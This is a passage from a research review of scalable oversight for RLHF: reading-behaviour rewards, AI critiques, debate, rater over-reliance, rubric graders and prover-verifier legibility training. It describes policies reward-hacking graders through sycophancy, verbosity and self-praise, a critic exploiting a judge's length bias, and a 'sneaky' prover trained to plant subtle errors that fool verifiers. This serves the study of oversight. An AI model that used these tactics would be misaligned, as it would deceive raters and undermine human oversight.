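Chang and colleagues suggest using people's reading behaviour as a training signal. Their method predicts which response a person prefers using features such as how long they spent on each one and how far they read. People tended to spend longer on a response they liked and to finish reading it. Mouse movements predicted choices slightly better than webcam-based eye tracking (62.7% accuracy against 60.9%).

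The researchers then used the predicted preferences to train eight small models by direct preference optimisation, and GPT-4.1 mini scored the models' answers from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from text alone raised the average score by 0.12 points, and adding mouse movements increased the gain to 0.35. Adding gaze as well reduced it to 0.19, perhaps because the webcam data were noisy. Training on the workers' stated choices raised the score by 0.11, but used a different version of the method because those choices came without a level of confidence. These results therefore don't show that mouse movements are a better guide than what people say they prefer.

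A policy could plausibly learn to exploit such a reward, although Chang and colleagues didn't test this. Their models had little opportunity to do so, because they were trained only once, on recorded comparisons of other chatbots' answers. With repeated rounds of training, a policy could gain by making people read for longer. People spend longer on a passage when it interests them, but also when it confuses them. A chatbot asked about a loan could also leave the monthly payment until the last line, so that people had to read that far to find it.

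The simplest way to exploit a reward based on mouse movements would be to write more, but the models trained on it wrote answers about 11% shorter than before. This result is reassuring only for one round of training. Exploitation is also limited in practice because people must read each new batch of answers to produce the reward. A developer might avoid this by training another model to predict reading behaviour from the text, but the policy could then exploit that model's errors too.

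It would be safer to use the traces to decide which verdicts to trust, because the policy would get no reward for holding people's attention. If a rater's pointer and gaze never reached the last paragraph, the developer could send the pair to someone else. But raters could learn to scroll to the bottom without reading.

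## Critiques and debate as help for raters

A rater with ten minutes to check a 50-sentence answer has 12 seconds per sentence. If an AI model picked out the five most doubtful sentences, the rater could spend two minutes on each, enough to redo a sum or look up a claim. Researchers call a comment that points out a possible mistake a critique. In an answer about a loan, for example, a critique might question the interest calculation. The rater would still have to decide whether the calculation is wrong, but wouldn't have to find it.

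A critique can also draw raters away from a flaw it doesn't mention. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) suggests, on the basis of a feasibility study, that a detailed AI critique influences which issues human supervisors attend to. Suppose unaided raters catch 30% of serious errors. With a critique, they catch 80% of the errors it mentions but only 10% of the rest, because they spend their time on the critic's list. If the critic mentions a share c of all errors, raters catch:

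0.8c + 0.1(1 − c)

In an example with invented numbers, a critic points out 60% of errors, and raters who read its critiques catch 52% of all errors. The critiques help overall as long as the critic points out more than about 29% of errors. But raters catch the errors it misses only a third as often as they would without critiques. Training a policy on these raters' verdicts would therefore reward such errors more than before, and as the policy made more of them, the critic would point out a smaller share of all errors. Few experiments measure how often raters catch what the critic misses.

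### Finding flaws in summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early large test of whether a model's critiques help raters find flaws. Raters checked short summaries, each covering one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The passages ran roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words, and raters read only as much as they needed. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from a model and could adopt any of them with a click.

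Some of the summaries came from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw and recorded what it was. Unaided raters found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, although they had no time limit. Raters with critiques found it 45% of the time and took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more flaws to write down.

With the model's critiques, raters made more valid criticisms per summary (0.96, up from 0.62), and they didn't just accept whatever the model suggested. The people who had written the misleading summaries judged 71% of these raters' criticisms valid, almost the same share as for unaided raters (73%).

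Critiques also changed how raters judged model-written summaries with no planted flaw. Unaided raters found fault with 54% of these and gave them an average score of 5.6 out of 7. With critiques, they found fault with 78%, and the average fell to 4.9. Most of the extra criticisms were minor, though serious ones increased too. The model's critiques mostly pointed out omissions, which is useful because readers find these especially hard to notice.

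This task differs from ordinary RLHF, in which raters usually choose between outputs. Saunders and colleagues first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with, so their results don't show that critiques lead to better choices.

A critique can only help with flaws that the model explains. The researchers therefore tested how well the model could recognise flawed summaries, using the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether a summary was flawed. Their results suggest that even large models recognise some flaws that they cannot or do not put into words. Larger models wrote better critiques of their own summaries, even though those summaries were harder to criticise. But the researchers found no clear sign that the ability to explain flaws was catching up with the ability to recognise them. If a policy makes an error that the model recognises but does not explain, the rater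 gets no warning from a critic built on the same model.

### CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic called CriticGPT to review code that ChatGPT had written. They used RLHF, so people had to rate the critiques, and a critique can look convincing without being right. To make the rating easier, the researchers had contractors insert subtle bugs into the code and describe them, so the contractors knew what a good critique should find. The contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic and were supposed to keep only bugs that it missed at least once in three attempts.

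For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with the programming language, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attribute this mainly to the contractors making fewer comments, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. The reviews weren't hurried, so a longer time limit alone probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

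Inserted bugs may differ from the ones models make, so McAleese and colleagues also used natural bugs that raters had caught during ChatGPT's training. These are more realistic but easier for people to spot, since someone already has. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for natural bugs and more than 80% of the time for inserted bugs.

In another condition, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques. The edited critiques were much more comprehensive than those people wrote alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The editing mostly improved accuracy. CriticGPT's critiques included invented bugs and trivial complaints much more often than people's did, and the edited critiques fell in between. Contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but less often added their own.

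Critiques with more comments catch more real bugs but also contain more false alarms. CriticGPT's search method lets developers choose the balance, by generating 28 candidate critiques and selecting the one with the highest value of:

reward model score + λ × number of passages flagged

Here λ is a weight, and higher values favour longer critiques. The best λ for a hurried rater may be lower than the one that finds the most bugs. Suppose checking a comment takes two minutes and the rater has ten. A critique with ten comments includes the bug 60% of the time, but the rater can check only half of them, so the chance of confirming the bug is 30%. A critique with three comments includes the bug only 40% of the time, but the rater can check all three, so the chance is 40%. (These numbers are invented too.) McAleese and colleagues say they don't know which balance is best for RLHF.

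OpenAI researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had marked "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they decided that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second rater checked "flawless" answers without critiques, the figure was 6%. Part of this gap may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and some reviewers may have accepted its critiques without checking them. Even so, the result suggests that ordinary ratings had missed many flaws.

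The researchers did not test whether critiques lead to a better policy, because they considered it too expensive to train one policy on ratings made with a critic's help and another on ratings made without it. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones. If the critic regularly misses a certain kind of error, raters who rely on it will too.

### Debate between two models

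A rater who reads a critique has to decide alone whether it is justified. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models defend opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. If one model says a loan costs $433.33 a month, its opponent can point out that the calculation ignores repayments, and the judge only has to settle that point. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

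Early experiments with people found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave judges one argument for each of two answers. The questions came from QuALITY, the dataset that Wen and colleagues later used to test whether RLHF makes errors harder to catch. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, added counter-arguments from freelance writers. Its 16 judges had up to five minutes per judgement and could look at the story in that time.

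After reading arguments and counter-arguments, judges chose the right answer 72.2% of the time, chose the wrong one 20.7% of the time, and otherwise abstained. Without either, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when the researchers gave judges a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reports a very different result on the same dataset. The debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo that had read the story, which the judges had not. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. In a third condition, called consultancy, the judge could question a single model that argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Judges in this condition were right 78% of the time.

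Much of the difference probably comes from what information the judges had without a debate. In the experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw no arguments could still search the story and see relevant quotations from it, so the comparison measured what the arguments added to the quotations. Khan and colleagues' unaided judges had only the question and the two answers. A debate gave judges both arguments and quotations, so the 28-point gain includes the benefit of seeing the evidence. Software also checked the debaters' quotations against the story, and the researchers told judges to trust only those that matched. Debaters could still quote selectively, but they couldn't easily pass off an invented line as real.

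The time limit may also have mattered, but it was probably not the main problem. In Parrish and colleagues' pilot study, the median judge took 73 seconds to read the first arguments and make a choice, and later spent only about two minutes on the story. Judges in the main experiment had five minutes to read the arguments, choose and search the story, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges had no story to search. The debaters also differed, because Khan and colleagues had a model generate 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. Their debates ran for three rounds.

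A rater who can open a source but has no time to read it all is more like the judges in the experiments by Parrish and colleagues. The study by Khan and colleagues applies more to raters who can't consult the evidence themselves. Khan and colleagues also selected their judges. They chose 21 of the 30 people they had trained, based on how well these people agreed with one another and explained their choices.

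Khan and colleagues also tested more persuasive models, this time with AI judges. The judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar finding from other researchers, in which judges agreed with stronger consultants more often and were right less often. In ordinary RLHF, a chatbot is more like a consultant than a debater, since it argues for its own answer and no other model has the task of refuting it.

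### Debates with current models

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with 507 people and Claude Opus 4.5. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between two specific claims, read a debate of up to 600 words and chose again. Neither they nor the debaters had a hidden text to consult.

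Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant improvement, and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. But the debate group started well below chance and finished only modestly above it, so people who judged a single debate were still wrong about 42% of the time. The groups also seem to have had fewer than 100 people each, so random variation could account for the difference between their final scores.

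Combining several judges' choices worked better. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting amplifies whichever way most judges lean, so it only helps if the debate first moves most of them towards the truth. Letting judges discuss the debate in a group did not help. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate, about 28% of the total, were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% of judges overall. A developer could use the confident verdicts and send the others for a slower check.

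These debaters had not trained against the judges, and such training could teach them to exploit a judge's habits. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker AI model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length.

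The researchers then limited critiques to at most 150 words. With this limit, the judge stayed accurate for much longer than without a critic, and the share of problems solved peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%. Training directly on known answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. No people judged these debates, so the experiment doesn't show which habits a critic would exploit in a human rater.

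### When raters trust the assistant too much

Even an honest assistant can make raters worse at judging if they stop thinking for themselves. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which would defeat the purpose of having human raters.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured this by having people check sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. An AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers showed different parts of this work to separate groups of raters. They focused on 280 sentences the assistant was unsure about. It was right about 60.5% of these, while unaided raters averaged 69.3%.

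The more of its thinking the assistant showed, the more raters followed it. Raters who saw its quotations, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when it was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. But when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, and overall its help did not reliably improve their accuracy. The raters had been warned repeatedly that the assistant could be misleading.

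Showing only search results and quotations worked best. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant was right, and didn't fall when it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). Quotations direct raters to evidence but let them draw their own conclusions. This result fits with the null results of Parrish and colleagues, who included quotations in both conditions because they had already found that quotations helped.

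Jain and colleagues also tried a short form of debate, in which raters saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This prevented over-reliance, but it didn't help when the assistant was right. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the debate. Quotations alone led to significantly higher accuracy.

People can also judge only the cases where they are more accurate than the AI. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's answer when its confidence was high and used the majority view of several raters for the rest. Accuracy over all 1,918 sentences was 87.7% for the AI alone, 89.3% with unaided raters and 91.3% with raters who saw quotations. Practice may explain part of the gain from quotations, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, accuracy with unaided raters was 90.3% under the same arrangement.

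By then, quotations no longer helped the raters, and seeing the assistant's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than when they worked alone. A developer who tested an assistant on new raters and then kept using it could therefore end up with worse labels than the raters would have produced without it.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on a wider range of questions. When GPT-5-mini was unsure, people were shown its two most likely answers with brief explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain was statistically unclear. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second,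 even when the second was correct. This is weaker evidence of harm than Jain and colleagues found, because accuracy didn't fall when the model was wrong.

Raters' confidence may not protect them much. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, truth had an advantage over falsehood only with people who were already very confident. But participants were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their initial answers, and 45% of those confident answers were wrong.

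Developers can reduce deference by having raters commit to a verdict before they see the AI's advice, which Jain and colleagues note has worked in earlier studies. This would also give developers a record of what raters notice without help, but raters would have to spend part of their limited time searching without the critique.

Xu and colleagues also tried to focus people's effort by splitting each question into about nine smaller ones and asking mainly about those on which the model had low confidence. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long stories but fell by 41.7 points on a set of graduate-level science questions. The sets averaged only about 15 test questions, so these figures are rough.

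The method did not help people at all in judging whether an AI was being deceptive. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model would produce subtasks about the gardening advice. None of the subtasks involved checking whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, so people completed them without ever considering that question.

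## Automatic tests, AI graders and outputs trained to be checkable

Critiques and debates leave the final verdict to a person with limited time. A developer can avoid this by using software to set the reward. For the loan question, a program could return 1 if the final figure is $386.66 and 0 otherwise. An answer of $433.33 would get 0 however neat it looked.

### Rewards from automatic tests

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It suits mathematics and programming, where software can look for an exact match or run tests. But as *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) notes, it depends on having a correct answer to check against.

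Many requests have no such answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that responses to open-ended questions vary too much for simple matching. A program can't look up whether a cover letter is persuasive or whether a summary leaves out the main point.

Even a good test checks only part of an output. A response to a loan question could reach the correct answer of $386.66 through two mistakes that cancel out, and still earn the full reward. A wrong output can also pass a weak test, as happened when Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests.

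### AI graders and rubrics

Where no test exists, a developer can have an AI model grade the answers, usually against a rubric written for the prompt. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this reward:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here K is the number of criteria and w is the weight of each one. The grader sets s to 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an automatic test is a rubric with a single criterion that software can check.

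Suppose a rubric for cleaning a bathroom has three criteria: the answer lists the products needed (weight 2), puts the steps in a sensible order (weight 2) and recommends opening a window (weight 1). An answer whose last sentence says to mix bleach with ammonia can meet all three and get the full score of 1. If the developer adds a criterion against dangerous mixtures, with a weight of 5, the score falls to 0.5, but only if the grader notices that sentence.

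*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines gaps in the rubric and mistakes by the grader. The researchers trained policies against one AI grader and evaluated them with three frontier models from other families. Stronger training graders made fewer mistakes that the policy could exploit, but still made some. Stronger graders also didn't help when the rubric omitted important faults. In that case, judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the original model. Those judges were also AI models, so their disagreement suggests, but doesn't prove, that the answers got worse.

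A developer can look for such exploitation during training by adding a second grader. *Rubric Dropout* did this every 20 training steps, grading the policy's answers to unfamiliar prompts with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. It counted how often the training grader marked a criterion as met when the stronger model did not. This reveals the training grader's mistakes unless the stronger model makes them too.

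### Whether AI graders favour the same surface cues

AI graders don't get bored or lose money by checking carefully, but they can still prefer answers that look good. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, prefers answers with bold type and lists. When Bharadwaj and colleagues compared AI graders with people, the two differed most over length and vagueness, and the graders also favoured sycophantic answers more than people did.

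Different grader models have different biases. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style bias ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, and finds that the effect of verbosity varies by model family. A correction that works for one company's grader may therefore fail for another's. Policies trained on rubrics have exploited such weaknesses. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists sycophancy, verbosity and self-praise among the known exploits.

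Graders also respond to labels that have nothing to do with the text. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), researchers told graders who had supposedly written each answer. GPT-4o favoured experts over people in general, people over AI models, and AI models over unknown authors. Swapping the "human" and "unknown" labels shifted its verdicts by 7% on one dataset and 14% on another. The researchers added the labels themselves, but a policy might produce a similar effect by claiming expertise in its answer.

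### Whether AI graders check the whole answer

An AI grader receives every word of an answer, so it can't stop reading halfway as a person can, but it can still miss errors more often in some parts of the answer than in others. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tested this by varying where an error appeared in long responses. A 2024 version of GPT-4o generally found fewer errors as responses got longer, and did worse when the error was in the middle than when it was at the beginning or end. A smaller reward model handled longer responses better but was most accurate when the error was near the end.

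That is roughly where human raters skip the most words, so an AI grader could complement a human one. But training a policy against GPT-4o alone would do less to discourage errors in the middle of a long answer.

Length alone doesn't predict how well AI graders do. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) sorted the outputs in six datasets by length and found a different pattern in each. In one, some graders were more accurate on longer outputs. People's accuracy doesn't steadily fall with length either. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), the estimated chance that participants would respond correctly when an AI answer was wrong was 54% for medium-length answers, 31% for long ones and 25% for short ones. Short answers may give readers too little to check.

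AI graders can also neglect the reasoning when they recognise the final answer. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, took correct solutions to maths problems and made the reasoning faulty without changing the answer. They shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, removed information from the question or replaced the argument with a circular one. Graders had to give full marks only to flawless solutions.

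The nine models tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but were much worse at marking down the spoiled solutions. GPT-5 marked them down 51.6% of the time, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 83.4% of the time. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that derived the number of trucks in a toy collection from an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and credited the solution with an equation it didn't contain.

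Sun and colleagues found that models often worked out the answer themselves and then confirmed that it matched. When the researchers replaced the internal activity produced by the right answer in open models with activity produced by a wrong one, many of the verdicts changed. The right answer was therefore part of the reason these models accepted bad reasoning. An AI grader that works this way adds little to an automatic test, which already checks the answer.

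The researchers also tested 195 people, who spent about three minutes on each item and earned a small bonus for each correct response. They solved 80.8% of the problems and marked down 74.5% of the spoiled solutions, a much smaller gap between solving and grading than most models had. But people saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones, so their scores aren't directly comparable. People were close to chance at noticing a missing step. Some might have forgiven a skipped step they could easily fill in, although the instructions told them to count it as a flaw.

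### Correct answers that became harder to check

If an automatic test rewards only the final answer, nothing in the reward keeps the explanation readable. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, measured how this kind of training affects readability. They took a model from the GPT-4 family that they had lightly fine-tuned on mathematics, including solutions written by people, and trained it with PPO on grade-school maths problems, using a program to check its answers.

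The model became much more accurate, but its solutions got longer because it solved each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answers were correct.

The researchers then had 75 contractors judge solutions from before, during and after this training, allowing 45 seconds for each. The contractors saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions and never learned whether their verdicts were correct. They could reliably tell right from wrong in the original model's solutions, but became less accurate and slower as training went on. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that their errors nearly doubled. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model couldn't solve reliably, where people most need to check its work.

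Legibility, meaning how easily a reader can tell whether an output is correct, declined because the reward didn't depend on it. This training used no human ratings or reward model, and nobody rewarded the model for fooling people. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, training favoured outputs that seemed right. Lower accuracy in judging solutions also doesn't mean that people approved more wrong ones, since they might just as easily reject a right solution they can't understand.

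### Training against a small verifier

To keep solutions readable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model to convince a much weaker one. They adapted the prover-verifier game, an earlier idea in which a prover writes solutions and a verifier judges them. Their main verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. They hoped that solutions a small model could check would also be easier for a hurried person to check.

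In each round, the verifier first learns to score correct solutions above wrong ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then practises on a separate set of problems, with instructions to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It earns reward for solutions that convince the verifier, provided they are correct when it was told to be helpful and wrong when it was told to be sneaky. The sneaky instructions ask for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid.

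For the next round, the researchers add solutions from both provers to the verifier's training data and start again from the original models. The verifier therefore trains on tricks that worked in the previous round as examples to reject.

The reward depends on how a solution compares with others that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role. If V is the verifier's score and V′ is V minus the average for the group, then:

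- R = V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role
- R = −V′ if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role
- R = −1 if V′ is zero or below

A solution fits the helpful role if its answer is right and the sneaky role if its answer is wrong. Four solutions with an average score of 1 would earn these rewards:

| V | V′ | Answer | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
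| 4 | 3 | Right | 3 | −3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | Wrong | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | −3 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The main rule penalises the helpful prover more for the unconvincing right answer than for the slightly convincing wrong one. The researchers chose to put convincingness first because training worked better that way. They also tried a rule that gave a fixed penalty to every solution that didn't fit its prover's role. Under that rule, the two provers kept writing in noticeably different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of checking the maths. Under the main rule, a small classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round, but only about as well as chance by the last.

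In early rounds, the sneaky prover could convince the verifier with strange arguments. One solution to a problem about lemonade sales discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. By the fourth round, it was making errors like one in a problem about painting three rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet. A gallon covers 400 square feet, so the job needs 2.875 gallons, or three cans, but the solution gave 3.25 gallons and rounded up to four cans. The rest of the solution followed correctly from that figure, so a reader had to redo the division to find the mistake.

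The sneaky prover also needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the first round, none of the researchers' attacks beat a verifier one hundredth the size of the prover within the training limit.

### What it did for human checkers

The contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions in the same 45-second test. Over successive rounds they became faster and more accurate, although the prover had trained against a small model rather than people. By the end, the prover solved many more problems than the original model, and the contractors could check its solutions about as well as the original's.

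The model trained to be checkable solved fewer problems, however, than the model trained only for correctness. OpenAI says it improved about half as much. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives their accuracies as about 60% and 80%, respectively. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. They say they could also have stopped training the correctness-only model earlier, when its solutions were less accurate but easier to read, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

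The evidence about deliberately misleading solutions is much weaker. In an earlier pilot study, ten contractors had one minute to judge each of the sneaky prover's solutions, and they became less accurate in later rounds. The paper's abstract presents this as a finding, but the researchers warn that the study had design flaws. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so fatigue could explain some of the decline, although practice should have made them more accurate. The main test avoided this problem by assigning solutions at random and limiting each person to four hours.

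The pilot also tested a prover rewarded only for convincing the verifier, not for being right, which is close to ordinary RLHF. The verifier learned from the prover's wrong solutions between rounds and became harder to fool, but people were no better at judging the solutions. This test had the same design flaws, so it is only weak evidence that a better verifier isn't enough to make outputs easier for people to check.

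### Known answers, easy maths and the right verifier

The method needs problems with known answers to train the verifier and reward the prover. The researchers hope that legibility learned on such problems will carry over to others, but they didn't test this. They used one dataset of fairly easy problems with standardised solutions. An argument about whether to change jobs has no final number to check, and a longer version could be more convincing without being easier to verify.

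The verifier also has to be the right size relative to the prover. When it was about a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training became unstable and produced degenerate solutions. One solution, to a problem about the age of a girl's father, contained repeated promises to define "useful concepts", followed by a calculation of a dollar amount. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become more robust over the rounds. The researchers admit that better training settings might have helped in both cases. Even so, a developer would probably have to find the right size again for each new model.

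### Separating the solution from the explanation

Some of the legibility tax may come from using the same text both to solve a problem and to explain the solution. A model might do better if it solved the problem in messy notes and then wrote a clear version for the reader. Kirchner and colleagues suggested this, and Kim and Lee tried it. They trained one model only to solve grade-school problems and a second, the translator, to rewrite the first model's solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers.

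The translator gave the same answer as the solver 99.8% of the time, so accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 56.9%. A single model trained for both jobs reached only 22.3%. The reward also penalises the translator for making the solver's wrong answers unusually convincing, which ordinary preference training may encourage. But Kim and Lee used small, older models and didn't test whether people could check the translations more accurately. They judged legibility by looking at examples, which had become shorter and more structured.

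### Legibility in more recent models

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured whether a model's explanations help a reader judge its answers. They had AI graders judge each answer without its explanation, then sorted the answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether the grader had judged it correctly. The graders then judged the answers again with the explanations, and the score is their average accuracy across the four groups. Because each group counts equally, a grader that accepts every answer scores 50%, even if 90% of the answers are right.

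Zhu and colleagues tracked two small open models through the usual stages of training. Accuracy rose by up to 56 points, but the models' explanations became barely more useful for checking answers. On grade-school maths, one model's explanations enabled graders to reject 71.7% of the wrong answers that had fooled them at first. After direct preference optimisation, this fell to 60.2%. The researchers suggest that the training made explanations for wrong answers more fluent, which removed signs of error.

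That result is closer to ordinary training than most of the experiments on misleading outputs, because the models went through a standard pipeline that nobody had designed to produce errors. But as with the programs that Wen and colleagues studied, the remaining errors may just be subtler. The graders were also AI models, though in a separate test their verdicts agreed moderately well with those of 19 students who judged competition maths answers. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation. That test didn't compare explanations from before and after preference training.

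Zhu and colleagues found that adding new information to an explanation helped the graders, but rewriting it in a different style or with better-calibrated confidence didn't. For maths, they compared the explanation with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of an outside fact-check. A clearer layout can't reveal an error if nothing in the explanation conflicts with it.

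In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave two much weaker models parts of the long working that current reasoning models write before they answer, and measured how often the weaker models could then reach the right answer. Of the 12 open reasoning models tested, GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate but came 11th on this measure. The overall correlation between accuracy and this measure was weaker than that example suggests (−0.39), and Kimi K2 Thinking, which was also among the most accurate models, came first.

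Existing reward models don't seem to encourage this kind of legibility. Among problems that every model had solved, Roytburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between reward scores and how much the working helped weaker models. In maths, working that helped weaker models more was also easier for a weak model to check, but this didn't hold in graduate-level science, where the checker may lack the necessary facts.

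DeepSeek-R1's working was long and often repetitive, and it came third on a measure that wasn't tested on people. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) found that people rated R1's working the least comprehensible of four kinds of explanation, below summaries of the same working. Repeating every step may help a small model, but it may also keep a person with 45 seconds from finding the step that matters.
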